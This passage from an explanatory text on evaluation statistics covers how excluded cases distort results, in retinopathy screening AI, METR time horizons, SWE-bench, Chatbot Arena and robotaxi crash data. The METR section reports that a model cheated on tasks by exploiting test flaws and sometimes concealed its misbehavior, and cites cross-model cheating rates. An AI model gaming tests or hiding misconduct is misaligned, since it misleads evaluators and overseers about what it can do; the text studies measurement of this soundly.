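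*Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (2023), a study in Dominica, excluded patients if a human grader could not read the photographs of either eye. Its planning assumptions show how much such exclusions can matter. The researchers expected about 10% of patients to have unreadable photographs and 30% to need referral to an eye clinic. They expected the AI system to detect 93% of the patients who needed referral and clear 89% of the others. Suppose that 1,000 people come for screening and that those with unreadable photographs are as likely to need referral as the rest.

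| What happens to the 100 unreadable patients | Patients needing referral who get it | Other patients sent to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The study leaves them out | 251 of 270 (93%) | 69 of 630 (11%) |
| The program sends them to the clinic | 281 of 300 (94%) | 139 of 700 (20%) |
| The program sends them home | 251 of 300 (84%) | 69 of 700 (10%) |

If everyone with an unreadable photograph goes to the clinic, the program finds slightly more disease, but the clinic sees 420 patients instead of 320. If they all go home, the program misses another 30 people who need care. The published 93% would be the same either way.

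An AI system can also decline too rarely. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes one used at a health center in Moga, India. Human graders could not read 50 of 686 eyes, and 21 of the 50 had cataracts. The AI system rejected only four eyes, all among those 50, and graded the other 46.

Of the 109 eyes that the human graders could read and that needed referral, the system detected about 86, or 78.9%. The published totals imply that it also referred about three of the 46 unreadable eyes it graded and cleared the other 43. If every unreadable eye should be referred, 159 eyes needed referral. The system referred about 93 of them, counting the four it declined to grade, so its detection rate falls from 79% to 58%. Nobody knows how many of the 43 cleared eyes had retinopathy, but many had a cataract or another problem that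 made them hard to photograph.

Older records give some idea of how ill these patients are. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012) followed 3,567 people whose first photographs were unreadable. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some, and 28% again had unreadable photographs. They were also older, with an average age of 72. In a US program for American Indians and Alaska Natives, *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (2018) examined the records of 799 patients with unreadable photographs. Sight-threatening disease was not much more common among them than among other patients. But the sample included only people who had a full eye examination within a year, and those who never came back may have been different. (A later section explains how to set limits on results when outcomes are missing.)

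Scotland's program gives patients with unreadable photographs an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye. This takes a trained examiner's time, so it makes sense to reduce how many patients need it. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* (2019), a study of human graders using a hand-held camera, widening the pupils cut the share of patients with at least one unreadable eye from 31.0% to 11.4%. If a study leaves unreadable photographs out of its accuracy figures, widening the pupils could make a screening program look worse, because the photographs that become readable are probably harder to grade than the rest.

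## Which tasks and attempts should count when an AI system is tested?

The people who run a test can also distort a score by what they leave out. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, got three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model had cheated.

### Three results for one model

METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and gives AI systems the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the system gets six runs at each task, and METR then fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve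 is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the system has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the system works, since AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

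METR defines cheating as exploiting flaws in the test, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup.

| Attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
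| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last figure, nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, would put it far ahead of both.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The interval around the first is wide, and the second and third are above 16 hours, where METR considers horizons measured with these tasks unreliable. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

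### Why discarding attempts is not neutral

Discarding the attempts that involved cheating can also give the wrong success rate. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks and could complete 40 of them honestly. It cheats on 40 attempts and passes the test each time. The table shows its measured success rate under each rule.

| When the model cheats | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating discarded | Cheating counts as success |
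|---|---|---|---|
| Only on attempts that would have failed | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| At random | 24% | 40% | 64% |
| Only on attempts that would have succeeded | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The right answer is 40% in every row, but each rule gives that answer in only one. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives the right answer if cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have done the task. But a model that has found a working solution has little to gain from cheating, so the first row is probably more realistic than the second.

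GPT-5.6 Sol does not seem to have cheated at random. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so every otherwise usable run on those tasks must have involved cheating. If a model cheated at random on half of its runs, this would happen on only one task in 64. Cheating may have been more common on those tasks because they were too hard, or because flaws in them made cheating easy. Either way, the curve then relied on shorter tasks, which provide little information about where success falls to 50%. This is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

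The best rule depends on what the user wants to know. A company that needs working software should count cheating as failure, because the work hasn't been done. But METR gives priority to tests that help it judge how dangerous AI systems are, and for that purpose underestimating a system's abilities is the worse error. If the model could have done some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, the estimate of 11.3 hours is too low. Rerunning the tasks with their flaws fixed would give a better answer than any way of counting the old attempts.

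Every rule also depends on catching cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Undetected cheating counts as success, so a model that hides its cheating better gets a longer horizon. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehavior.

Models also differ widely in how often they cheat. On CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, the rate ran from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Those rates may not carry over to METR's tasks, especially because METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how much a model cheats. But if the differences on those tasks are anywhere near this large, the choice of rule could easily change how the models rank.

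### Which human attempts, and which tasks

METR also has to decide which human attempts count. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded. Suppose that five people try a task. Three finish in two, three and four hours, and the other two give up but would have needed ten hours each. Under METR's method, an AI system that completes the task gets credit for a 2.9-hour task, while the geometric mean for all five people would be 4.7 hours.

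*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. These figures are tentative because they come from a blog post by a pseudonymous author who used AI to write nearly all the code. METR believes its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the project than an employee would. That error works in the opposite direction from leaving out failed attempts, and it isn't clear which is larger.

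The choice of tasks matters much more. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when AI systems have to operate a computer by looking at the screen than on its usual tasks. Even within software, METR chooses self-contained tasks that have clear instructions and can be graded by a program. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these tidy tasks make AI systems look better than they are at real work, where goals are vague. METR's results support part of this argument, since AI systems did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

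The set of tasks also changes over time. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised another 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Horizons measured before and after such a change are comparable only if the old and new tasks are equally hard for their length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that length can be a poor guide to difficulty. Using the 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems, Fithian estimated that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

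In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tried to make the tasks more like research work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer tasks and some that need judgment. In one of these, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are closer to what Naam wants, but their scores depend on graders' opinions, which outcome metrics were supposed to avoid.

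### 477 problems out of 500

Testers may also drop whole tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench, was a standard test of software repair for about eighteen months. It has 500 problems, and a system solves one if its repair passes tests hidden from it.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a score of 74.9%. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains that this covered only 477 problems, because the solutions to the other 23 did not reliably pass on OpenAI's computers. GPT-5 therefore solved about 357 problems. OpenAI's older model, o3, scored 69.1% on the same basis.

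| The 23 omitted problems | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 74.9% | 69.1% |
| Count as failures | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Count as solved | 76.1% | 70.5% |

The omission makes little difference when comparing the two OpenAI models, but it matters more when comparing them with other companies' models. A rival that scored 73% on all 500 problems would rank below GPT-5 if the 23 problems are left out and above it if they count as failures. GPT-5's two scores differ by 3.4 points, which is also large relative to progress on the test. OpenAI later noted that the best published score rose only six points, to 80.9%, over about half a year.

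OpenAI left 23 problems out of GPT-5's score for a reason to do with its computers, not GPT-5's answers, and it published the list. Counting those problems as failures would therefore not give a better estimate of GPT-5's ability. If GPT-5 would have done about as well on them as on the rest, 74.9% is the right figure. However, each tester left out a different set. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests, reports that Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the faults that had led it to omit the others and used all 500 for later models. Epoch used 484. Scores that differ by a point or two may therefore reflect different sets of problems. A tester could avoid this by also publishing the score on the problems that everyone used.

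### Removing faulty problems

Removing faulty problems from a test can make the test less accurate if the tester looks for only one kind of fault.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Many tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so repairs that worked still failed the tests.

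These 82 problems are about 16% of the test. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, barely above the 80.9% that the best models had reached. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training.

The audit could not show how many tests were too lenient, because OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed, and models usually "solve" a problem when its test lets a wrong repair pass. To see why this matters, suppose a benchmark has 500 problems, of which 420 are sound, 40 have tests that nobody can pass, and 40 have tests that anyone can pass. A model solves 60% of the sound problems.

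| Problems in the test | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 292 | 58.4% |
| The 40 impossible ones removed | 292 of 460 | 63.5% |
| All 80 faulty ones removed | 252 of 420 | 60.0% |

The two kinds of fault nearly cancel in the original test. Removing only the impossible problems moves the score further from the true 60%.

An audit based on one model's failures can also favor that model. Suppose o3 fails a faulty problem that a rival solves by a lucky guess. Auditors would find the problem and remove it, and the rival would lose a success. But if the rival fails a faulty problem that o3 happens to solve, auditors would not check it, and the rival's failure would still count. OpenAI avoided this by giving up the benchmark instead of rescoring the models on the remaining problems.

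Even a sound filter can also change scores a lot. SWE-bench Verified was itself a cleaned version of an older test. Engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, run with the best openly available software, solved 33.2% of the new set, double its score on the older test. Much of the increase probably came from removing problems with unfair tests. But only 45 of the 500 remaining problems would take an engineer more than an hour. If long problems are more likely to have unclear instructions, the filter would also have removed many of the hardest ones.

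OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. This audit did look for lenient tests, which human reviewers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. A review by AI agents, with a human check, put the figure at 4.1%.

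The best score on SWE-Bench Pro also suggests that some broken tasks are too easy to pass. If nobody could pass a broken task, scores could not go much above 70%, but the best model had reached 80.3%. It must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, either because their tests were lenient or because it guessed, or had seen, what the tests required. The audit probably missed some lenient tests, because the reviewers examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious, partly based on failed attempts.

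Correcting a faulty problem is safer than removing it, because the problem then stays in the test. Correction is easier in mathematics, where a problem usually has one answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, is part of a corrected version of its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Deleting that many would have left a much smaller test, and perhaps an easier one, since authors are more likely to make mistakes in complicated problems. The hardest tier still shrank from 50 problems to 43. Scores on the corrected problems also can't be compared directly with older ones, such as the 26.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on FrontierMath in 2025.

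### Keeping only questions that models failed

Some test builders filter questions in the opposite direction. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam wanted a test that would stay difficult, so they tried draft questions on leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and kept questions that those models failed. Those models were therefore bound to get low scores.

Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of answering each question in one half of a draft and a 50% chance in the other half, so it would score 30% on the whole draft. The organizers ask it every question once and remove those it gets right. It has failed all the questions that remain, so its score on those attempts is zero by construction. If it takes the finished test again, it will get some questions right, because its answers vary. The finished test contains 45 of every 50 harder questions and 25 of every 50 easier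 ones, so the model's expected score is

(45 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.5) / 70 = 24%

This is six points below its score on the draft. If the organizers had used four such models and kept only questions that all four failed, each model's expected score would be 13%. An equally good model that was not used as a filter, and was strong on different questions, could still score 30%. The test would then show a 17-point gap between two models of the same ability.

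Working out the size of this effect on Humanity's Last Exam would require the models' results on the questions that the organizers rejected, as well as the final scores. In OpenAI's figures from August 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 5.4%, o3 20.2% and GPT-5 24.8%. GPT-4.1 is closely related to GPT-4o, so it probably fails many of the same questions, and the filter may have lowered its score too. Some of the gap between GPT-4.1 and the newer models could therefore come from the filter, but most of it may well be real, because the newer models also did much better on tests without such a filter.

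Such filtering does little harm if people use the test to compare later models with one another. But the early scores are not good evidence that AI systems could answer hardly any expert questions, because the organizers had removed the questions those systems could answer.

### Entering many models and publishing one

Companies can also select which of their models receive a public score. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

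Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the site before choosing one to release. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 including versions on a separate leaderboard for images. The paper's conference version adds that one company tested 27 private versions before publishing a model that took second place.

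Even if all the versions were identical, the best score would be too high, because each score is partly luck. If the luck has a standard deviation of s points, the best of 10 identical versions should score about 1.5s above the true value, the best of 27 about 2s and the best of 50 about 2.2s.

To show that this can happen, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more, which makes these results less striking.

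The paper also simulates the advantage, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another. LMArena, which operates the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated scores and how much they vary were invented. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new votes come in.

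LMArena's estimate is believable if the gain comes only from luck. After 3,000 votes, the score of a model that wins about half of them has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score among 50 identical versions would be about 14 points too high, close to LMArena's figure. For 20 versions to produce a gain of 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, so most of the variation between them would have to come from real differences.

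*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that makes the same case as LMArena, argues that real differences between versions are not a problem, because a benchmark ought to help companies find their best model. This is partly right. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 15 points, and luck adds random error with a standard deviation of 10. The version with the best score will be about 36 points above the average. About 25 of those points are real, and 11 are luck that should disappear when new people vote.

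But the 25 points reflect a real advantage only among people who vote on Chatbot Arena. A version may win there because voters like its answers, even if it is no better at the work other users need. Singh and colleagues add that the model on the leaderboard may differ from the one customers can use. A company that enters only one version also can't pick the best of several, so it can rank below a rival whose models are worse on average. LMArena replies that any company may test as many versions as the site can handle, and that it helped Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work, test nine.

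LMArena also stresses that it publishes only the score of the model that a company releases. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that this misses the main problem, which is that a company can use the scores to choose which model to release and keep the rest secret. Readers of the leaderboard then can't tell whether a company made one excellent model or made 27 and released the one that scored best.

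Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. LMArena agreed only to mark a score as provisional if the company tested more than ten versions in parallel, and to remove the mark once the released model has 2,000 new votes. The mark warns readers that luck may have raised the score. But if the 2,000 or more votes from the testing period still count, half or more of the lucky gain could remain when the mark is removed. Counting only votes cast after the company has chosen which version to release would remove that bias.

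## What can be learned about the cases that were left out?

Suppose an AI system answers 80% of the questions it receives and gets 90% of those right. It has then answered 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all the questions correctly. Nobody knows how it would have done on the other 20%, but it could have gotten anywhere from none to all of them right, so its accuracy on the full set must be between 72% and 72% + 20% = 92%.

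### Bounds without assumptions

If a system has coverage c and is right on a share a of the questions it answers, its accuracy over all questions lies between

ca and ca + (1 − c)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − c, the share of questions the system declined. Asking it another thousand questions won't narrow the gap unless it declines a smaller share of them.

The same method works for any score with a best and a worst value. If 10% of eye photographs are unreadable and 30% of the other patients need referral, then between 27% and 37% of all patients need it. The Brier score of a single forecast lies between 0 and 1. Ben, who skipped the coin flips in the first example, averaged 0.0575 on the half of the questions he answered, so if he had answered them all, his average would have been between 0.029 and 0.529. Ann's 0.149 is inside that range, so the bounds can't show which of them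 is the better forecaster.

Bounds can settle a comparison when coverage is high. If a system answers 95% of the questions and gets 90% of those right, its overall accuracy is between 85.5% and 90.5%, depending on how it would have done on the other 5%. It is therefore more accurate than a rival that answers every question with 84% accuracy, but it could be more or less accurate than a rival that answers every question with 88% accuracy.

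Economists call this partial identification, because the data only limit the answer to a range. A judge can narrow the range by adding assumptions one at a time. If she assumes that the first system would do no better on the questions it declined than on those it answered, the upper limit falls from 92% to 90%. If each question has four options and the system would do at least as well as random guessing on the declined questions, the lower limit rises from 72% to 77%. Readers who doubt either assumption can go back to the wider range.

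### Reweighting to the target population

A judge can do more if she knows what kinds of cases are missing. She measures the results separately for each kind and then averages them, using each kind's share of the target population as its weight. (Risk adjustment for surgeons follows the same idea.)

Suppose an automated driving system does most of its driving on highways. The table gives crashes per million miles.

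| | Share of the system's miles | Share of human miles | System's crash rate | Human crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 90% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cities | 10% | 60% | 3 | 2.5 |
| Overall | | | 0.75 | 1.66 |

The system's overall rate is 55% below the human rate, yet human drivers are safer on both kinds of road. If the system drove the human mix of miles, its rate would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.0, which is 20% above the human rate. If the human drivers instead drove the system's mix, their rate would be 0.61, and the system's rate of 0.75 would be 23% higher.

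The two calculations agree here because people do better everywhere. If the system had only 0.3 crashes per million highway miles, it would be slightly safer than people on its own mix of roads (0.57 against 0.61) but more dangerous on the mix that people drive (1.92 against 1.66). A regulator should use the first comparison to decide whether the system may continue driving where it drives now, and the second to decide whether it should replace all human driving.

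Reweighting makes the result depend heavily on the kinds of cases that are rare in the data. If the system has driven ten million miles, only one million were in cities, with about three crashes. By chance, it might have had one crash there or six, and the reweighted rate would then have been 0.8 or 3.8 instead of 2.0.

The method also requires every kind of case in the target population to appear in the data, which statisticians call overlap. If the system has never driven on snow, there is no snow crash rate to reweight. Bounds don't help much, because a crash rate has no natural maximum. But the judge can calculate how high the missing rate would have to be to change her conclusion. Suppose that 5% of human miles are on snow, that people have 1.66 crashes per million miles overall, and that the system has 1.0 on the other 95%. The system would match the human rate overall if its rate on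 snow were (1.66 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 14.2. She can ask an engineer whether 14 crashes per million miles on snow is plausible.

Finally, within each category, the miles the system drove must be like the miles it didn't drive. If it drives in cities only on sunny mornings, its city rate is a poor guide to how it would do there at night. Most disputes about real self-driving cars are about whether this condition holds.

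### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several US cities through June 2026. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

The human rates come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Waymo then adjusts for where its taxis drive within each city. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown, so their average is 3.2. If a taxi company does 80% of its driving downtown, it should be compared with the rate people would have if they did the same,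 which is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. A company with a rate of 4 would be 23% better than that, but without the adjustment it would look 25% worse than people.

Place matters a great deal in the real data too. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with injuries, per million miles.

| | Waymo | Human drivers, adjusted for place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
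| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

The human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. If Waymo had compared its Phoenix taxis with San Francisco's drivers, it would have found a reduction of 92% instead of 71%.

Waymo also corrects for human crashes that nobody reports to the police, which a federal study puts at 32% of injury crashes. If it does this by dividing the human rate by 0.68, the overall human rate without the correction would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

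The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. If taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, which seems likely, this omission makes Waymo look worse than it is.

Another objection is that the taxis sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people in other vehicles and on the street, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes, so empty taxis can't explain most of the difference.

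### Which human drivers?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it wants to measure how its taxis affect the current level of safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Both points are reasonable, but the figures can't show whether Waymo is safer than a careful driver.

It is easier to check whether the taxis benefit from being newer than most cars. Waymo cites its study with the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars seems to matter little here.

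Robotaxis can also be compared with professional drivers. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an opinion article in favor of robotaxis, discusses a report by the New York group Open Plans that compared Waymo with the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Waymo had fewer injury crashes, 0.71 per million miles against 2.15. But the report claimed that Waymo had a higher rate of crashes with a death or serious injury, based on three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles and 16 crashes by the New York drivers in 1.75 billion. Those rates are about 0.014 and 0.009 per million miles, and their 95% intervals overlap (0.003 to 0.040 and 0.005 to 0.015), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

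The report's injury counts are also a problem. Waymo's human benchmark for serious injuries is 0.21 per million miles, about 23 times the figure for New York's professional drivers, although the rates for all injuries are fairly similar. Differences in driving are unlikely to explain a gap this large, so the two sources probably define or record serious injuries differently. The overlap condition isn't met either, because New York doesn't allow driverless taxis and Waymo therefore has no record there to compare.

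### An independent check

Waymo's staff wrote much of the research behind its figures, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. That study passed peer review, and Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat the calculation. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. According to Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, the institute counted only crashes serious enough that police would normally report them. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

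The 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but the two figures measure different outcomes. An earlier Waymo study, summarized in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The institute itself found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

The results varied by city. Streetsblog USA gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes police would report. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Hughes, 2026) reports a rate in Austin 4% higher than for human drivers, but Waymo was still testing there and had driven few miles.

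Jacobs points out that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. Waymo may drive more on slow streets, but a driver who avoids most crashes on fast streets could also have a larger share on slow ones. People had about 0.32 crashes on slow streets per million miles of all driving (8% of 4.06), and Waymo had 0.64 (half of 1.28). If both did the same share of their driving on slow streets, Waymo would be twice as likely as people to crash there and 83% less likely to crash elsewhere. More plausibly, Waymo drives more on slow streets, or police records miss many of the human crashes there. Either would mean that part of the 68% comes from a difference in roads or records. To find out how much, the institute would need Waymo's mileage by speed limit.

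Even so, Waymo's lead is large, and it appears in two data sets that record different outcomes. None of the known gaps in the adjustment seems big enough to reverse that lead on city streets in warm places. The data contain almost no evidence about freeways or snow.

### Tesla's comparison

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver watches and takes over when necessary. The driver chooses when to turn it on, so the miles it drives are a selected set. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting the company's application for European approval, compares FSD with people driving Teslas that have modern safety features. The table gives major collisions per million miles in North America in 2025.

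| | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local roads | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | | | 0.200 | 0.507 |

FSD's collision rate is 61% lower than the manual rate when all miles are combined. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as manual drivers, its rate would have been 0.262, or 48% lower. Tesla avoids the mistake of combining the miles in its dossier by reporting each type of road separately. FSD's rate is lower on all four types, by between 40% and 69%.

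But road type is the only driving condition Tesla adjusts for. The dossier acknowledges that the figures for the whole fleet don't account for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, all of which may affect when people turn FSD on. For example, suppose that 10% of manual miles on every type of road are in difficult conditions, such as heavy rain at night, with ten times the usual risk. If people never use FSD in those conditions, its collision rate will be 1/1.9 of the manual rate, or 47% lower, even if FSD makes no difference to safety. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether selection is this strong, but it wouldn't have to be extreme to account for the whole adjusted difference.

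Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same objection in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. He cites reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. Miles driven in glare then count as manual driving. People who pay for FSD may also be more careful drivers, or live where the roads are better.

Crash rates also depend on the rule for assigning crashes. Tesla's public safety report counts a crash against FSD if the system was on within the last five seconds, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a collision, Tesla counts it as manual. The table lists 382 major collisions for FSD and 12,668 for manual driving. If Tesla used the five-second rule for the table too, and 100 of the manual collisions began as mistakes by FSD, moving them to FSD's count would raise its rate by 26% and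 lower the manual rate by less than 1%.

Some crashes may be missing altogether. In a letter to the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) notes that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. Crashes during manual driving could go missing in the same way, so the missing data biases the comparison only if this happens more often with one kind of driving.

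### The "U.S. average"

Tesla has also made much larger claims, including that FSD is ten times safer than human drivers. These claims compare FSD with the average American car. Tesla calculates the average miles per collision by dividing the miles Americans drive by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car needed towing. It counts its own major collisions mainly by whether an airbag deployed, and many cars that need towing have not deployed an airbag.

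Reuters asked the University of Michigan researcher Marco Benedetti to compare Teslas with other cars using only airbag crashes for both. Tesla's advantage fell from ten times to about three, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*. The remaining difference is partly due to the cars' ages, since the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American car is 12.8. Koopman calculates that one of Tesla's comparisons falls from 5.9 times to 1.8 times if the baseline is manually driven Teslas with modern safety features instead of the average car. The highway figures in the table also give 1.8.

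Tesla reports the national average separately for highways and other roads, but the federal data don't divide crashes the way Tesla does. The company therefore splits the national rate using the proportions it finds among its own manually driven cars. This assumes that other Americans' crashes divide between the two kinds of road as Tesla drivers' crashes do, so it isn't an independent adjustment for road type.

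Telegraph India's *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* reports that ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called the figures misleading marketing. Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions. It says on its website that the data on towed cars are the closest match in severity, that the comparison with manually driven Teslas is the most valid one, and that the benefit is "clear and undeniable". Tesla is right about the comparison with manually driven Teslas, but the benefit is not undeniable while the company can't adjust for weather or time of day.

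Changes in the mix of roads can also mislead Tesla's critics. The pseudonymous blogger Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, reports that FSD now drives fewer miles per collision, and that the share of its miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the 2025 rates in the table, that shift would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 7% even if the software stayed the same. A larger increase would need another explanation.

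Tesla's European claim is that FSD is 4.1 times safer than manual driving. EVwire gives the counts behind it.

| | FSD collisions | FSD distance | Manual collisions | Manual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 3 | 65.5 million km | 137 | 578.1 million km |
| Other roads | 9 | 36.6 million km | 490 | 717.6 million km |

Adjusting to the mix of roads driven manually lowers the factor from 4.1 to 3.1. FSD had only 12 collisions in total, so chance could put even the unadjusted factor between about 2.4 and 8.

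Other companies' records are harder to check. US rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles those vehicles drive, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for companies that choose to publish their mileage. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish it.

### When a decision hides the outcome

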